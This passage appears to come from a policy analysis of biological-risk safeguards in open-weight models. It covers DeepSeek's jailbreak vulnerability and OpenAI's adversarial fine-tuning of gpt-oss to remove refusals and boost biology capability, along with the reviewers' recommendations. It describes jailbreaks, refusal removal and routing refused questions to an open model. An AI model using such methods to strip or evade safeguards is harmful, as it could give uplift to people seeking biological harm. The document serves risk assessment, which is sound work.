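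The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, also found DeepSeek's models vulnerable to jailbreaks. It evaluated R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 in September 2025. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The announcement gives no separate result for biology.

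CAISI had an interest in the result. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates". But DeepSeek's own results for R1 without its filter are almost as bad as CAISI's for R1-0528, so there is little reason to doubt the finding.

### Later DeepSeek models

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, a much more capable open-weight model, in April 2026. CAISI found that it performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI tested general science but not biological risk, and it published no results on V4 Pro's safeguards at that time. But OpenAI's o3, which is older than GPT-5, had already beaten most virology experts at troubleshooting, so Amodei's reassurance about the models of early 2025 doesn't necessarily apply to V4.

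CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) provides some evidence on V4's safeguards. DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biological questions than GLM-5.2 did, and all three Chinese models answered far more than the American models. CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no added filters, while the American models were closed and had their usual protections. The comparison shows what a user would encounter in practice, but it doesn't show whether V4 has weaker refusal training than an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss. CAISI scored whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, but not whether their answers were correct.

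Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that V4 Pro refused every openly harmful request they made, including biological ones, but that its safeguards failed almost completely under adversarial testing. CAISI's biological questions may have been refused less often because a dangerous question that looks like ordinary research is harder to recognise than an obvious request for a weapon.

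There is no known published test of biological risk for R1-0528, V4 or V4.1, and no known DeepSeek framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The company may be doing more in private. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relayed a September 2025 report in the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for "frontier risks", the most serious dangers from advanced AI. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and could not get a comment from DeepSeek. According to a version of the story on MEXC, which doesn't mention biology, the evaluation focused on whether models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks.

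Chang and Hsiao report that Beijing's caution leads Chinese companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. This may partly explain DeepSeek's silence, but it can't fully explain it, because another Chinese organisation has published risk evaluations. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed models for seven kinds of risk, including biological and chemical ones. It set "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks, and it published an updated assessment in 2026. As a state-backed laboratory, though, it may have more freedom to publish such evaluations than a company reporting on its own product.

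DeepSeek has disclosed equally little about data filtering. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores AI developers on openness, gave the company zero both for describing its public datasets and for describing how it collects web data. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether DeepSeek removed any hazardous biology content from its training data.

Other organisations can add safeguards to DeepSeek's models because the weights are public. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University made DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version with more safety training. Such versions only benefit people who want a safer model.

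### Is "minimal safeguards" a fair description?

The safeguards in the R1 weights can fairly be called minimal, especially for biology. Safety training led R1 to refuse many plainly harmful requests, but jailbreaks nearly always overcame that training, and the available evidence suggests that DeepSeek's models have seldom refused questions about biological weapons. DeepSeek's own service had more protection, because it also used a filter that made a large difference in the company's tests.

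Weak safeguards would matter less if DeepSeek had shown that R1 couldn't provide much uplift. Tests by Anthropic, a competitor, suggest that it probably couldn't, so the release may have added little danger. But Anthropic reported this after the weights were public, and DeepSeek has never published evidence that it knew this at the time of release.

| Advice | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test for biological risk before release | No public response | DeepSeek's published safety tests are general and came after the release |
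| Test versions that an attacker could create | No public response | DeepSeek tested R1 without its filter and with jailbreaks, but reported no adversarial fine-tuning |
| Filter hazardous biology from training data | No public response | DeepSeek has disclosed little about its data |
| Publish the results | Partly adopted | Detailed general results eight months after the release, but none for biology |
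| Set a threshold for withholding weights | No public response | There is no known DeepSeek safety framework |
| Filter the hosted service and help other hosts do the same | Adopted | DeepSeek runs a filter, published its review instructions and recommends that other hosts add one |

DeepSeek has not publicly declined any of this advice, but it may not have received it from anyone in biosecurity. No biosecurity organisation is known to have written to the company about R1, although China's official framework includes general advice to developers about biological weapons. The only known advice addressed to DeepSeek by name came from Amodei, who urged it to take concerns about misuse and AI autonomy seriously. He also said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, but that he hoped first that its engineers would come to work in the United States.

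## What did OpenAI find when it fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might?

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Before the release, it removed the larger model's refusals, trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, and tested the result. OpenAI calls this kind of adversarial fine-tuning "malicious fine-tuning". Neither Meta nor DeepSeek has reported doing it for biology. The altered model answered written biology questions very well, but it was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of what it classifies as High capability, and that the release would add little to what open-weight models could already do.

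### Why test an altered model?

One of OpenAI's tests requires long written answers about each stage of creating a biological threat. The released version of gpt-oss-120b scored 0% because it refused every question, while the altered version scored 71.5%. The altered version could search the web and had extra training, but much of the knowledge was presumably in the weights before that training. A developer that tested only the released version would have learned how often it refused, but almost nothing about the knowledge in its weights.

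Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's paper on the study, describe this as the key flaw in how developers had assessed earlier open-weight models. Those developers had reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, and attackers can change that. (This is a little unfair to Meta, which had also run a human planning study for Llama 3.)

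Besides removing a model's refusals, an attacker can train it to be better at dangerous biology. Wallace and colleagues point out that a model could also gain this ability by accident, because legitimate research uses the same skills. A company that fine-tuned gpt-oss to help its own scientists and then published the new weights might also make the model more useful to an attacker.

OpenAI had recommended this kind of testing in its submission to NTIA's inquiry on open weights, before it had to do any itself. The gpt-oss model card quotes the submission, in which OpenAI argued that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model, including fine-tuning.

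### The two questions

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capability of open-weight models. The first question concerns absolute risk, the total danger a model poses, and the second concerns marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond other open-weight models. The answers can differ because a model well below High could still be far better than anything else available for download, and a model at High might add nothing if several others had already reached that level.

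The High threshold comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, which also covers hacking and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from any model rated High. That rating would have been a serious obstacle to releasing gpt-oss, because the safeguards would have had to keep working on other people's machines.

OpenAI also trained a separate version of the model for hacking, which scored below the company's o3 model and didn't reach High either. It didn't train a version for self-improvement because it considered the model's abilities in that area too far from the threshold for fine-tuning to matter.

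### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect relevant biological data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of further training on an existing one.

That is a long way from a novice, and OpenAI defines High in terms of help to novices. The test is still relevant because the person who alters a model need not be the person who uses it. A capable group could pay for the fine-tuning once and post the result online, where anyone could download it. If even this group could not get the model to High, a less capable one presumably couldn't either.

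OpenAI took the attacker's role and used its own training methods to alter gpt-oss-120b. It made one version that almost never refused requests, and another that it also trained for biology and for finding information on the web. It did not alter gpt-oss-20b because it reasonably assumed that the larger model was more dangerous. It has not released either altered version.

The main closed model in the comparison was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most someone could get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. The open-weight models were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had planned to compare gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, but the other two came out during the study.

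### Results against the experts

OpenAI's paper reports four biology tests of its own. The table gives the scores for the version of gpt-oss-120b trained for biology, along with those for o3 and R1-0528.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss-120b | o3 | R1-0528 | Expert scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published procedures) | 28.2% | 39.2% | 23.8% | 42% median; 54% higher baseline |
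| TroubleshootingBench (finding errors in unpublished procedures) | 25.7% | 32.2% | 18.4% | 36.4% at the 80th percentile |
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 75.7% | 76.9% | 68.7% | 63% at the 80th percentile; 80% consensus |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | 71.5% | 72.0% | 74.4% | About 20% |

All three models were below the experts at troubleshooting and above most of them on the other two tests.

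OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions and asks for short written answers, which is harder than the multiple-choice original because a model can't guess from a list. (Meta's figure of 80.2% for the much smaller Muse Glimmer probably comes from the easier format.) Nineteen scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience also took OpenAI's version, and the altered gpt-oss scored 14 percentage points below their median.

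OpenAI's two documents describe the higher baseline of 54% differently. The model card calls it the consensus expert baseline, while the paper calls it the 80th percentile, a score that about four-fifths of the experts did not exceed. On a multiple-choice test, a consensus score uses the answer most experts chose for each question, so it can be higher than nearly any individual's score. The paper's label seems more likely to be right, since it is hard to identify the most common answer when everyone writes their own. The conclusion is the same either way, because every model also scored below the median.

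For TroubleshootingBench, a new test, scientists wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory that were not available online, then described what would go wrong if someone carried out a particular step badly. This deals with two complaints about ProtocolQA, that its errors are artificial and that a model may have seen the correct procedure during training. Twelve experts took a version with 52 questions. The altered gpt-oss scored about 11 points below the experts' 80th percentile, but OpenAI gives no median for this test, so it isn't clear how the model compares with a typical expert.

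The result is also less certain because the test has only 52 questions. A score of about 26% has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, if the questions are a random sample of the problems that could come up. The expert mark is uncertain too, since the 80th percentile of twelve people is close to the third-best person's score. The shortfall on ProtocolQA is more certain because that test has twice as many questions.

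On the tacit-knowledge test, the altered gpt-oss scored well above the 80th-percentile expert but below the experts' consensus score of 80%. R1-0528, which had been free to download for two months, also beat the 80th-percentile expert. The difference between the altered gpt-oss and o3 was too small to matter. Wallace and colleagues write that the altered gpt-oss was a point ahead, but their own chart shows o3 a point ahead, and the model card also puts o3 first.

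The experts scored roughly 20% on the long-form questions and all the models scored more than three times as high, so the test can no longer show that a model is safe. It also doesn't separate gpt-oss from its rivals, whose scores were within the margin of error. Another language model graded the answers, although OpenAI checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's. The model card also reports an older virology test, on which every model beat the average expert's score of 40%.

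gpt-oss stayed below High mainly because of its results on troubleshooting. In the model card, OpenAI reports that the model is notably strong on written questions about biology and harm but does not meet the company's indicative thresholds for debugging complex procedures. OpenAI adds that gpt-oss can't process images, which limits its usefulness for laboratory work that depends on seeing what has happened.

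### SecureBio's assessment

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio to compare the altered gpt-oss with o3 and R1-0528 on four more benchmarks. One was a text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test with 101 questions. Two others covered molecular biology and human pathogens, and Meta later used both for Muse Glimmer. The fourth, World-Class Biology, has 70 open questions on subjects that only a few specialists know well.

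On average, the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, and about 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing. This is more worrying than the result of OpenAI's own troubleshooting tests, where o3 was clearly ahead. It suggests that an attacker with enough money and skill could make gpt-oss nearly as good as OpenAI's best reasoning model of that spring, at least at answering biology questions.

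According to the model card, SecureBio went beyond these benchmarks by setting longer biological design tasks, having the models work as agents on tasks related to DNA fragments and screening, and probing them by hand. Across the whole assessment, it found the altered gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528 but was less reliable and had less depth than o3. This wider testing probably explains why the paper describes the two OpenAI models as similar while the model card puts o3 ahead.

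SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out too late. OpenAI did its own tests of both and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss. So the outside evidence is that an altered gpt-oss would have been somewhat better than the best open-weight model SecureBio tested. OpenAI's claim that other models had caught up rests on its own tests.

### Did removing biology from the training data help?

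OpenAI had filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of gpt-oss's training data, using a filter it had built for GPT-4o. It had also cut the text from several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, to see whether halving the biology data had made a difference. The two models are about equally good on general tests of science and mathematics, but OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's biology data in the same way. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have been worse than o4-mini at biology. But once OpenAI had removed the refusals from both models, they performed similarly on the biology tests.

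This result is disappointing for anyone who hoped that using less biology data would make a model safer, but it is not surprising. Important facts appear in many documents, so training on half of them probably still covers most of the facts. The reduction also applied to biology in general, most of which is harmless.

The result is much weaker evidence about filters that try to remove particular dangerous knowledge completely. Wallace and colleagues conclude that "pre-training filtering did not lead to easy wins", which is broader than their comparison supports. They say that OpenAI kept different amounts of biology data for the two models, but they don't say whether o4-mini's hazard filter was also different. If both models went through much the same filter, comparing them can't show what the filter achieved. The models presumably differ in other ways too, so even the finding about halving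 the data is tentative.

Wallace and colleagues also cautiously offer a more optimistic reading. If removing half the biology data did little harm to gpt-oss, an attacker might gain little by restoring it. This may be true of ordinary biology, but they list as a limitation that restoring the documents removed by the hazard filter could improve the model further, and they did not test this. The Johns Hopkins center had raised this risk with NTIA, and OpenAI was well placed to check it because it presumably still had the documents.

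### How close was this to the worst case?

Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the worst case, and in some respects they were probably better equipped than any real attacker at the time. They had OpenAI's internal training methods, which the company describes as field-leading, and specialist data, some of which they say takes more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have. They also had the model answer the same question many times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve its scores. That result makes it less likely that they missed an easy way to raise them.

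Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. The specialised training seems to have added relatively little, which is reassuring, but it also means that an attacker could get much of the benefit without a budget in the millions.

In other respects the study may have underestimated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and that the model had only basic tools. Specialised software, or a system that divides a task among several models, might have improved its performance. Attackers also have more time than OpenAI had. The published weights will not change, but training methods will improve and biological datasets will grow, so a 2025 test can only estimate what someone could have done with 2025 methods.

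The study also excluded some plausible ways for the model to become more dangerous. METR (2025), an outside reviewer of OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and publishes the new weights for others to build on. METR treated this case as out of scope because OpenAI assumed an attacker with fewer resources. But such a start-up may be a more likely source of a dangerous model than a terrorist group with a million-dollar computing budget, since the start-up would have a business reason to do the work and no reason to hide it.

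All of the tests were also proxies. They measured how well the model performed on tasks that are bottlenecks in creating a threat, mostly using harmless examples, and no novice attempted anything with the model's help. Comparing the model with PhD scientists shows whether it could stand in for an expert adviser, but it doesn't measure uplift. Someone who would have found none of the errors in a procedure might find a model that catches 28% of them quite useful, while even a model that beats the experts could be of little use to someone who can't tell when its advice is wrong.

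The 153-person laboratory trial provides some indirect evidence on this point. It found no significant uplift from closed models from the same summer, and if the altered gpt-oss was about as good as o3 or slightly worse, it probably would not have helped participants much more. But the trial was small, and OpenAI did not have the results when it released gpt-oss.

### Was the comparison with other open models fair?

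OpenAI compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with rival models that it had not fine-tuned. Wallace and colleagues didn't have the capacity to fine-tune every model in the comparison, and they say the results therefore underestimate what the rivals could do in an attacker's hands. On most of the tests, gpt-oss also had web browsing, which the open-weight rivals lacked.

These differences favour gpt-oss, so the comparison overstates its margin over the other models and therefore the marginal risk of releasing it. An attacker who put the same effort into Kimi K2 might well have got a model as good as the altered gpt-oss, in which case the release added even less risk than OpenAI's figures suggest. But the same gap in the evidence means that nobody knew how dangerous the existing open-weight models could become, which would have been useful to know in itself.

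Even with its advantages, the altered gpt-oss did not consistently beat its three rivals. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On TroubleshootingBench, however, both the altered and the released versions of gpt-oss beat all three rivals by a statistically significant margin. This exception matters because the test comes closest to measuring practical laboratory know-how, and models still fell short of the better experts on it. OpenAI acknowledges the result and says that gpt-oss may add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

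Two strong Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out during the study, and OpenAI's tests of them persuaded it that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. Earlier, when R1-0528 was the main comparison, SecureBio had found the altered gpt-oss generally better. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss a month or two sooner, it would have added more. Whether a developer should be able to rely on its competitors' releases in this way is a separate question, and Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against looking only at marginal risk.

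### Why OpenAI released the model

On 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed model that can browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as High capability in biology. OpenAI could protect ChatGPT Agent with safeguards on its servers, but it could not do the same for copies of gpt-oss that people run themselves.

OpenAI argued for releasing gpt-oss anyway because even the altered version was no better than o3, which was below High. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High, even after fine-tuning with the company's best methods. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release, alongside the comparison with other open-weight models. In the 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*,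 they say only that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release was limited.

The evidence that gpt-oss was no better than o3 is fairly strong, since OpenAI's tests and SecureBio's assessment broadly agree. Outsiders have much less evidence for judging whether o3 was below High. METR notes that o3 was close to the threshold and had beaten the expert baselines on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was then using, all but ProtocolQA. That test therefore seemed especially important to whether a model counted as High.

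OpenAI has not published the scores that would put a model at High. It told METR that it decides holistically, based on test results, threat models, available safeguards and other considerations. It later said that it also sets internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasons for them. Some judgement is unavoidable, because no set of benchmark scores shows exactly how much a model would help a novice. But without the thresholds, an outsider can't tell whether the altered gpt-oss missed High narrowly or by a wide margin.

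The size of that margin matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer can't correct a misjudgement later. Tse and colleagues argue for lower thresholds for open-weight models, but OpenAI assessed gpt-oss against the same High threshold that it uses for closed models. OpenAI did give marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases.

The release still seems defensible on the evidence available at the time. OpenAI had tested for a much more capable attacker than any other open-weight developer discussed so far had, the fine-tuned model performed below a closed model that had already been public for months, and comparable open-weight models were available to download. The published evidence can't establish how much room for error OpenAI had left itself.

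### Has anyone repeated the test?

OpenAI is not known to have repeated the full biological test on a later open-weight model. The test would also be worth repeating on gpt-oss itself. The weights haven't changed and the benchmarks still exist, but training methods have improved, so a second result would help show how quickly such estimates go out of date.

Outside OpenAI, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* how much more dangerous capability Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models show after their safeguards are removed, and found that the difference grows with model size. Researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Princeton and elsewhere have applied fine-tuning tests to open models of DNA and proteins, and CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in such models despite filtering. Neither project reproduces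 OpenAI's test, in which a developer put its full resources into making its own language model dangerous before deciding whether to release it.

Newer models are now much more capable than the ones OpenAI used as reference points. In April 2026, SecureBio tested OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 on the same four benchmarks it had used for gpt-oss and found that the model beat the expert scores on all of them. Three months later, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, including Luna, the cheapest and fastest, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). An open-weight model as capable as Luna would therefore count as High under OpenAI's framework before anyone had altered it.

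Wallace and colleagues had expected something like this in 2025, when they wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They said safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. They also called for investment in society's defences against biological threats.

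## Which outside recommendations on gpt-oss did OpenAI adopt or decline?

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise its plan for adversarial fine-tuning. They were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied cyberattacks by AI agents. Together they made 22 recommendations. In the model card, OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high urgency, and explains why it declined the other three urgent ones. It accepted most of the urgent advice on how to run and report its tests. METR had also asked OpenAI to publish its criteria for rating a model High, but OpenAI did not.

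OpenAI received the reviewers' recommendations before it fine-tuned gpt-oss, early enough for them to affect the experiment. It had first tried its method on o4-mini, one of its closed models. It then showed the reviewers a draft of its paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of the altered o4-mini taking the tests, and held a one-hour question session.

### What OpenAI changed

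Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find mistakes in published laboratory procedures. METR reports that an earlier version overestimated models' performance, and that OpenAI fixed the problems and reran the test on every model. OpenAI hasn't said how large the error was. The correction presumably lowered scores on one of the two tests where gpt-oss scored below the experts, so it mattered to the release decision.

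OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not available online. Scientists submitted more than 100 procedures, and OpenAI kept 52 after other experts checked them. Each procedure has three questions, but human experts answered only one, so OpenAI compared models with people on 52 questions instead of 156. Paying experts to answer the rest would have made the comparison more precise.

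OpenAI replaced an outdated virology test with the text-only version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. It also separated refusals from wrong answers in its results. Both score zero, but only a wrong answer suggests that the model lacks the knowledge.

The change to the attacker assumptions was less complete. METR had asked OpenAI to clarify how much computing power, expertise and data it assumed "low-resource" attackers would have. The published paper assumes an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars and leaves cost estimates for later. METR still counted the recommendation as implemented because the paper states its assumptions. A cost estimate would have been useful, because an attacker with much less money might achieve most of the same improvement in biology.

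The labels below for METR's six urgent recommendations follow METR's own judgement. The other labels rely on OpenAI's account, which describes those items only briefly.

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA | Fixed the test, reran all models and added TroubleshootingBench | Adopted |
| Train on data more like ProtocolQA | Had o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them | Adopted |
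| Report refusals separately | Gave results before and after removing refusals | Adopted |
| State the attacker's resources | Described a skilled, well-funded attacker | Adopted |
| Show how scores change with more attempts | Published results for one biology test and for hacking | Adopted |
| Update the virology test | Ran the newer version without images | Adopted |
| Explain the expert baselines | Described the experts and how it calculated their scores | Adopted |
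| Check the fine-tuning settings | Consulted its own researchers and changed settings where necessary | Adopted |
| Use stronger scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and manages its attempts) | Tried it for hacking | Partly adopted |
| Set out clear criteria for High and justify ProtocolQA | Explained why it used ProtocolQA but published no criteria | Partly adopted |
| Use repeated sampling in every test | Ran it for some tests only | Declined |
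| Drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds | Kept it | Declined |
| Combine results with those of closed models | Did not run the analysis | Declined |

### The three urgent recommendations OpenAI declined

One recommendation was to use best-of-N sampling in all the tests, which means letting the model attempt each task many times and keeping the best answer. OpenAI replied that it had done some of this work elsewhere and expected little benefit from rerunning everything.

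There is little evidence for that expectation in biology. Wallace and colleagues tested repeated attempts on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, where the altered gpt-oss already outperformed most experts, and they used the most common answer rather than the best one. If a model finds the mistake in a procedure on one attempt in four, its most common answer may well be wrong, but there is a 94% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is right. The real gain would be smaller, because models tend to repeat their errors and a novice might not recognise the right answer.

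Even so, the altered gpt-oss scored below the experts on the two short-answer troubleshooting tests, and OpenAI reported no repeated sampling on either. Wallace and colleagues list best-of-N sampling, with a language model picking the best answer, among the methods that might have raised the model's scores. In their hacking tests, letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps added less than four percentage points, which is more reassuring. But whether repeated sampling would help more on the biology tests remained open, and this reason is the least convincing of the three OpenAI gave.

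A reviewer recommended that OpenAI remove ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying that the test gave a unique safety signal, that removing it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for the gpt-oss release.

The last point is a good one, because a company that changes its criteria just before a release can be suspected of doing so to get the result it wants. The claim that ProtocolQA is unique is weaker, because OpenAI had just added TroubleshootingBench, which measures a similar skill. Still, using both imperfect tests is better than using one, especially since TroubleshootingBench is so small.

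Keeping ProtocolQA made the assessment stricter if a high score on any one test is enough for OpenAI to rate a model High. If a model has to beat the experts on every test, an extra test makes that rating harder to reach. OpenAI rated o3 below High even though it had beaten the experts on every biology test OpenAI was then using except ProtocolQA, which suggests something closer to the second rule. If so, keeping ProtocolQA also helped the case for releasing gpt-oss.

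**Combining results with closed models.** An attacker could put most of their questions to a better closed model and use the open-weight model only for those the closed model refuses. The recommendation appears to have been to estimate how well this combination would perform, counting the closed model's refusals as zero. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all the questions in its tests, because the questions were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. The analysis would therefore reveal little about whether an open-weight model could fill the gaps on truly malicious tasks.

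This is correct when a closed model refuses nothing, because there are then no gaps for gpt-oss to fill. OpenAI acknowledges that the long-form questions about biological threats were an exception. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored above the experts' baseline on those questions, so it could have supplied many of the answers that a closed model withheld.

The reply also doesn't address the reviewer's underlying concern. OpenAI's figures for o3 apply to an attacker who has completely defeated its safeguards. If those safeguards usually work, an attacker gets less help from o3 than those figures indicate, and publishing gpt-oss adds more than the comparison suggests. Harmless test questions can't settle this issue, but it is still just as important.

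### Why the totals don't match

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six of them as high urgency. It considers five of those six implemented and one, the request for clear criteria, partly addressed. Its table lists eight of the 17 as implemented, but METR also writes that the model card indicates nine. The ninth may be the request for criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented, or METR may have misread the card, where nine is the number of urgent recommendations OpenAI adopted from all the reviewers.

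OpenAI's figures are also hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made only five between them. But if METR marked six as urgent, the other six of OpenAI's 12 urgent items would have to come from those five. OpenAI's list of adopted recommendations also has ten entries, not eleven. The two organisations probably split or merged some items differently. The difference is small, but it makes "9 of 12" approximate.

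OpenAI did not adopt 11 of the recommendations, and the model card describes only the three urgent ones. The other eight have to count as "no public response", although METR reports that OpenAI gave it reasons privately. METR's table shows that OpenAI implemented five of the group's seven suggestions for drawing out the model's full abilities, but only two of its six for additional evaluations. OpenAI seems to have been more willing to improve its existing tests than to add new ones.

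### The dispute over unpublished thresholds

METR wanted to know which test results would make a model High capability, such as which expert scores it would have to beat. OpenAI's public definition of High capability is in words, without numerical thresholds. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an article on the April 2025 version of the policy, says that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests.

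OpenAI first replied only that it decides holistically. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI mentioned its "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not explain how it had registered them.

Pre-registering a threshold means committing to it before seeing the results, so that nobody can move it afterwards to get a preferred answer. Outsiders can check this only if the commitment is public or a third party holds a copy. METR would ideally have developers publish their thresholds and not change them for each new model. It recognises that new tests make this difficult, so it suggests that developers instead update the thresholds regularly and show them to the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

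A developer can publish a threshold and still explain why it departed from it. Some flexibility seems reasonable, because a rigid pass mark can mislead if the test is faulty, as an early version of ProtocolQA was. Publishing a pass mark also seems unlikely to help an attacker, and OpenAI has already published at least one. Its model card gives 36.4%, the experts' 80th-percentile score, as the indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench. How OpenAI combines such marks into a rating remains unknown. METR asked only for clear criteria and a justification of them. OpenAI had not asked METR to judge whether the justification was valid.

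Little had changed by May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, says that the company sets performance levels before testing and then makes a holistic judgement. The biological tiers are still described in words, without scores. The tier for models that help novices create known threats gives successful troubleshooting as an example of what they could do, which supports the decision to keep a troubleshooting test. OpenAI also says that, as a precaution, it has treated some models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

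OpenAI may yet publish more. In August, Constantin reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after a model called Astra neared the critical threshold for hacking (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

### The terms of METR's review

METR reviewed OpenAI's method but did not test gpt-oss. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) classes this kind of review as confirmatory, meaning the reviewer checks the developer's work instead of applying independent methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI developers have the infrastructure and expertise for such large fine-tuning experiments. This is a good reason for OpenAI to have done the training itself, but outside groups could still test the finished model independently, as SecureBio did.

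OpenAI limited the review to recommendations for additional tests or ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities. Each recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using obtainable data. An earlier version of the guidelines also covered mitigations, and METR made one low-priority suggestion about them, which OpenAI did not implement.

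The time limit made it more likely that OpenAI would act on the advice before the release, but it excluded some of the most informative studies. A laboratory trial with novices takes months, and training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out might also have taken too long. The reviewers may well have thought of such studies, but they had no reason under the rules to propose any.

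METR also did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing the weights, so its agreement that OpenAI had improved the method is not an endorsement of the release. None of the three reviewers is known to have published a view on whether the altered gpt-oss was below High. METR's recommendations went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the evidence before the release.

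METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its account, which it published in October 2025, eleven weeks after the release. METR reports that the approval process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI did require one material edit. METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft to discuss how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria. OpenAI considers drafts confidential, so it required METR to remove the comparison. OpenAI may apply that rule to every draft, but this edit removed evidence about the main point in dispute.

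### What SecureBio recommended

SecureBio was the only biosecurity organisation that reviewed the method, and it also tested the altered model. OpenAI summarised the test results but did not say which recommendations came from SecureBio, and SecureBio is not known to have published a list. It is therefore impossible to tell what SecureBio recommended or how much of it OpenAI accepted.

Confidentiality may be the reason. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 to illustrate its terms treat an assessor's work as confidential and require the assessor to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It also says that it offers to pay all assessors, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the results.

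SecureBio has since been able to publish more about its work on OpenAI's closed models. In 2026 it released its own report on GPT-5.5, which gives the dates of its access, the scores and what its experts found when they questioned the model by hand. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* adds that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model but that SecureBio kept control of its methods. A similar report on gpt-oss would be more valuable in one respect, because people can still download and alter the same weights OpenAI released in 2025.

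## What have other open-weight developers done?

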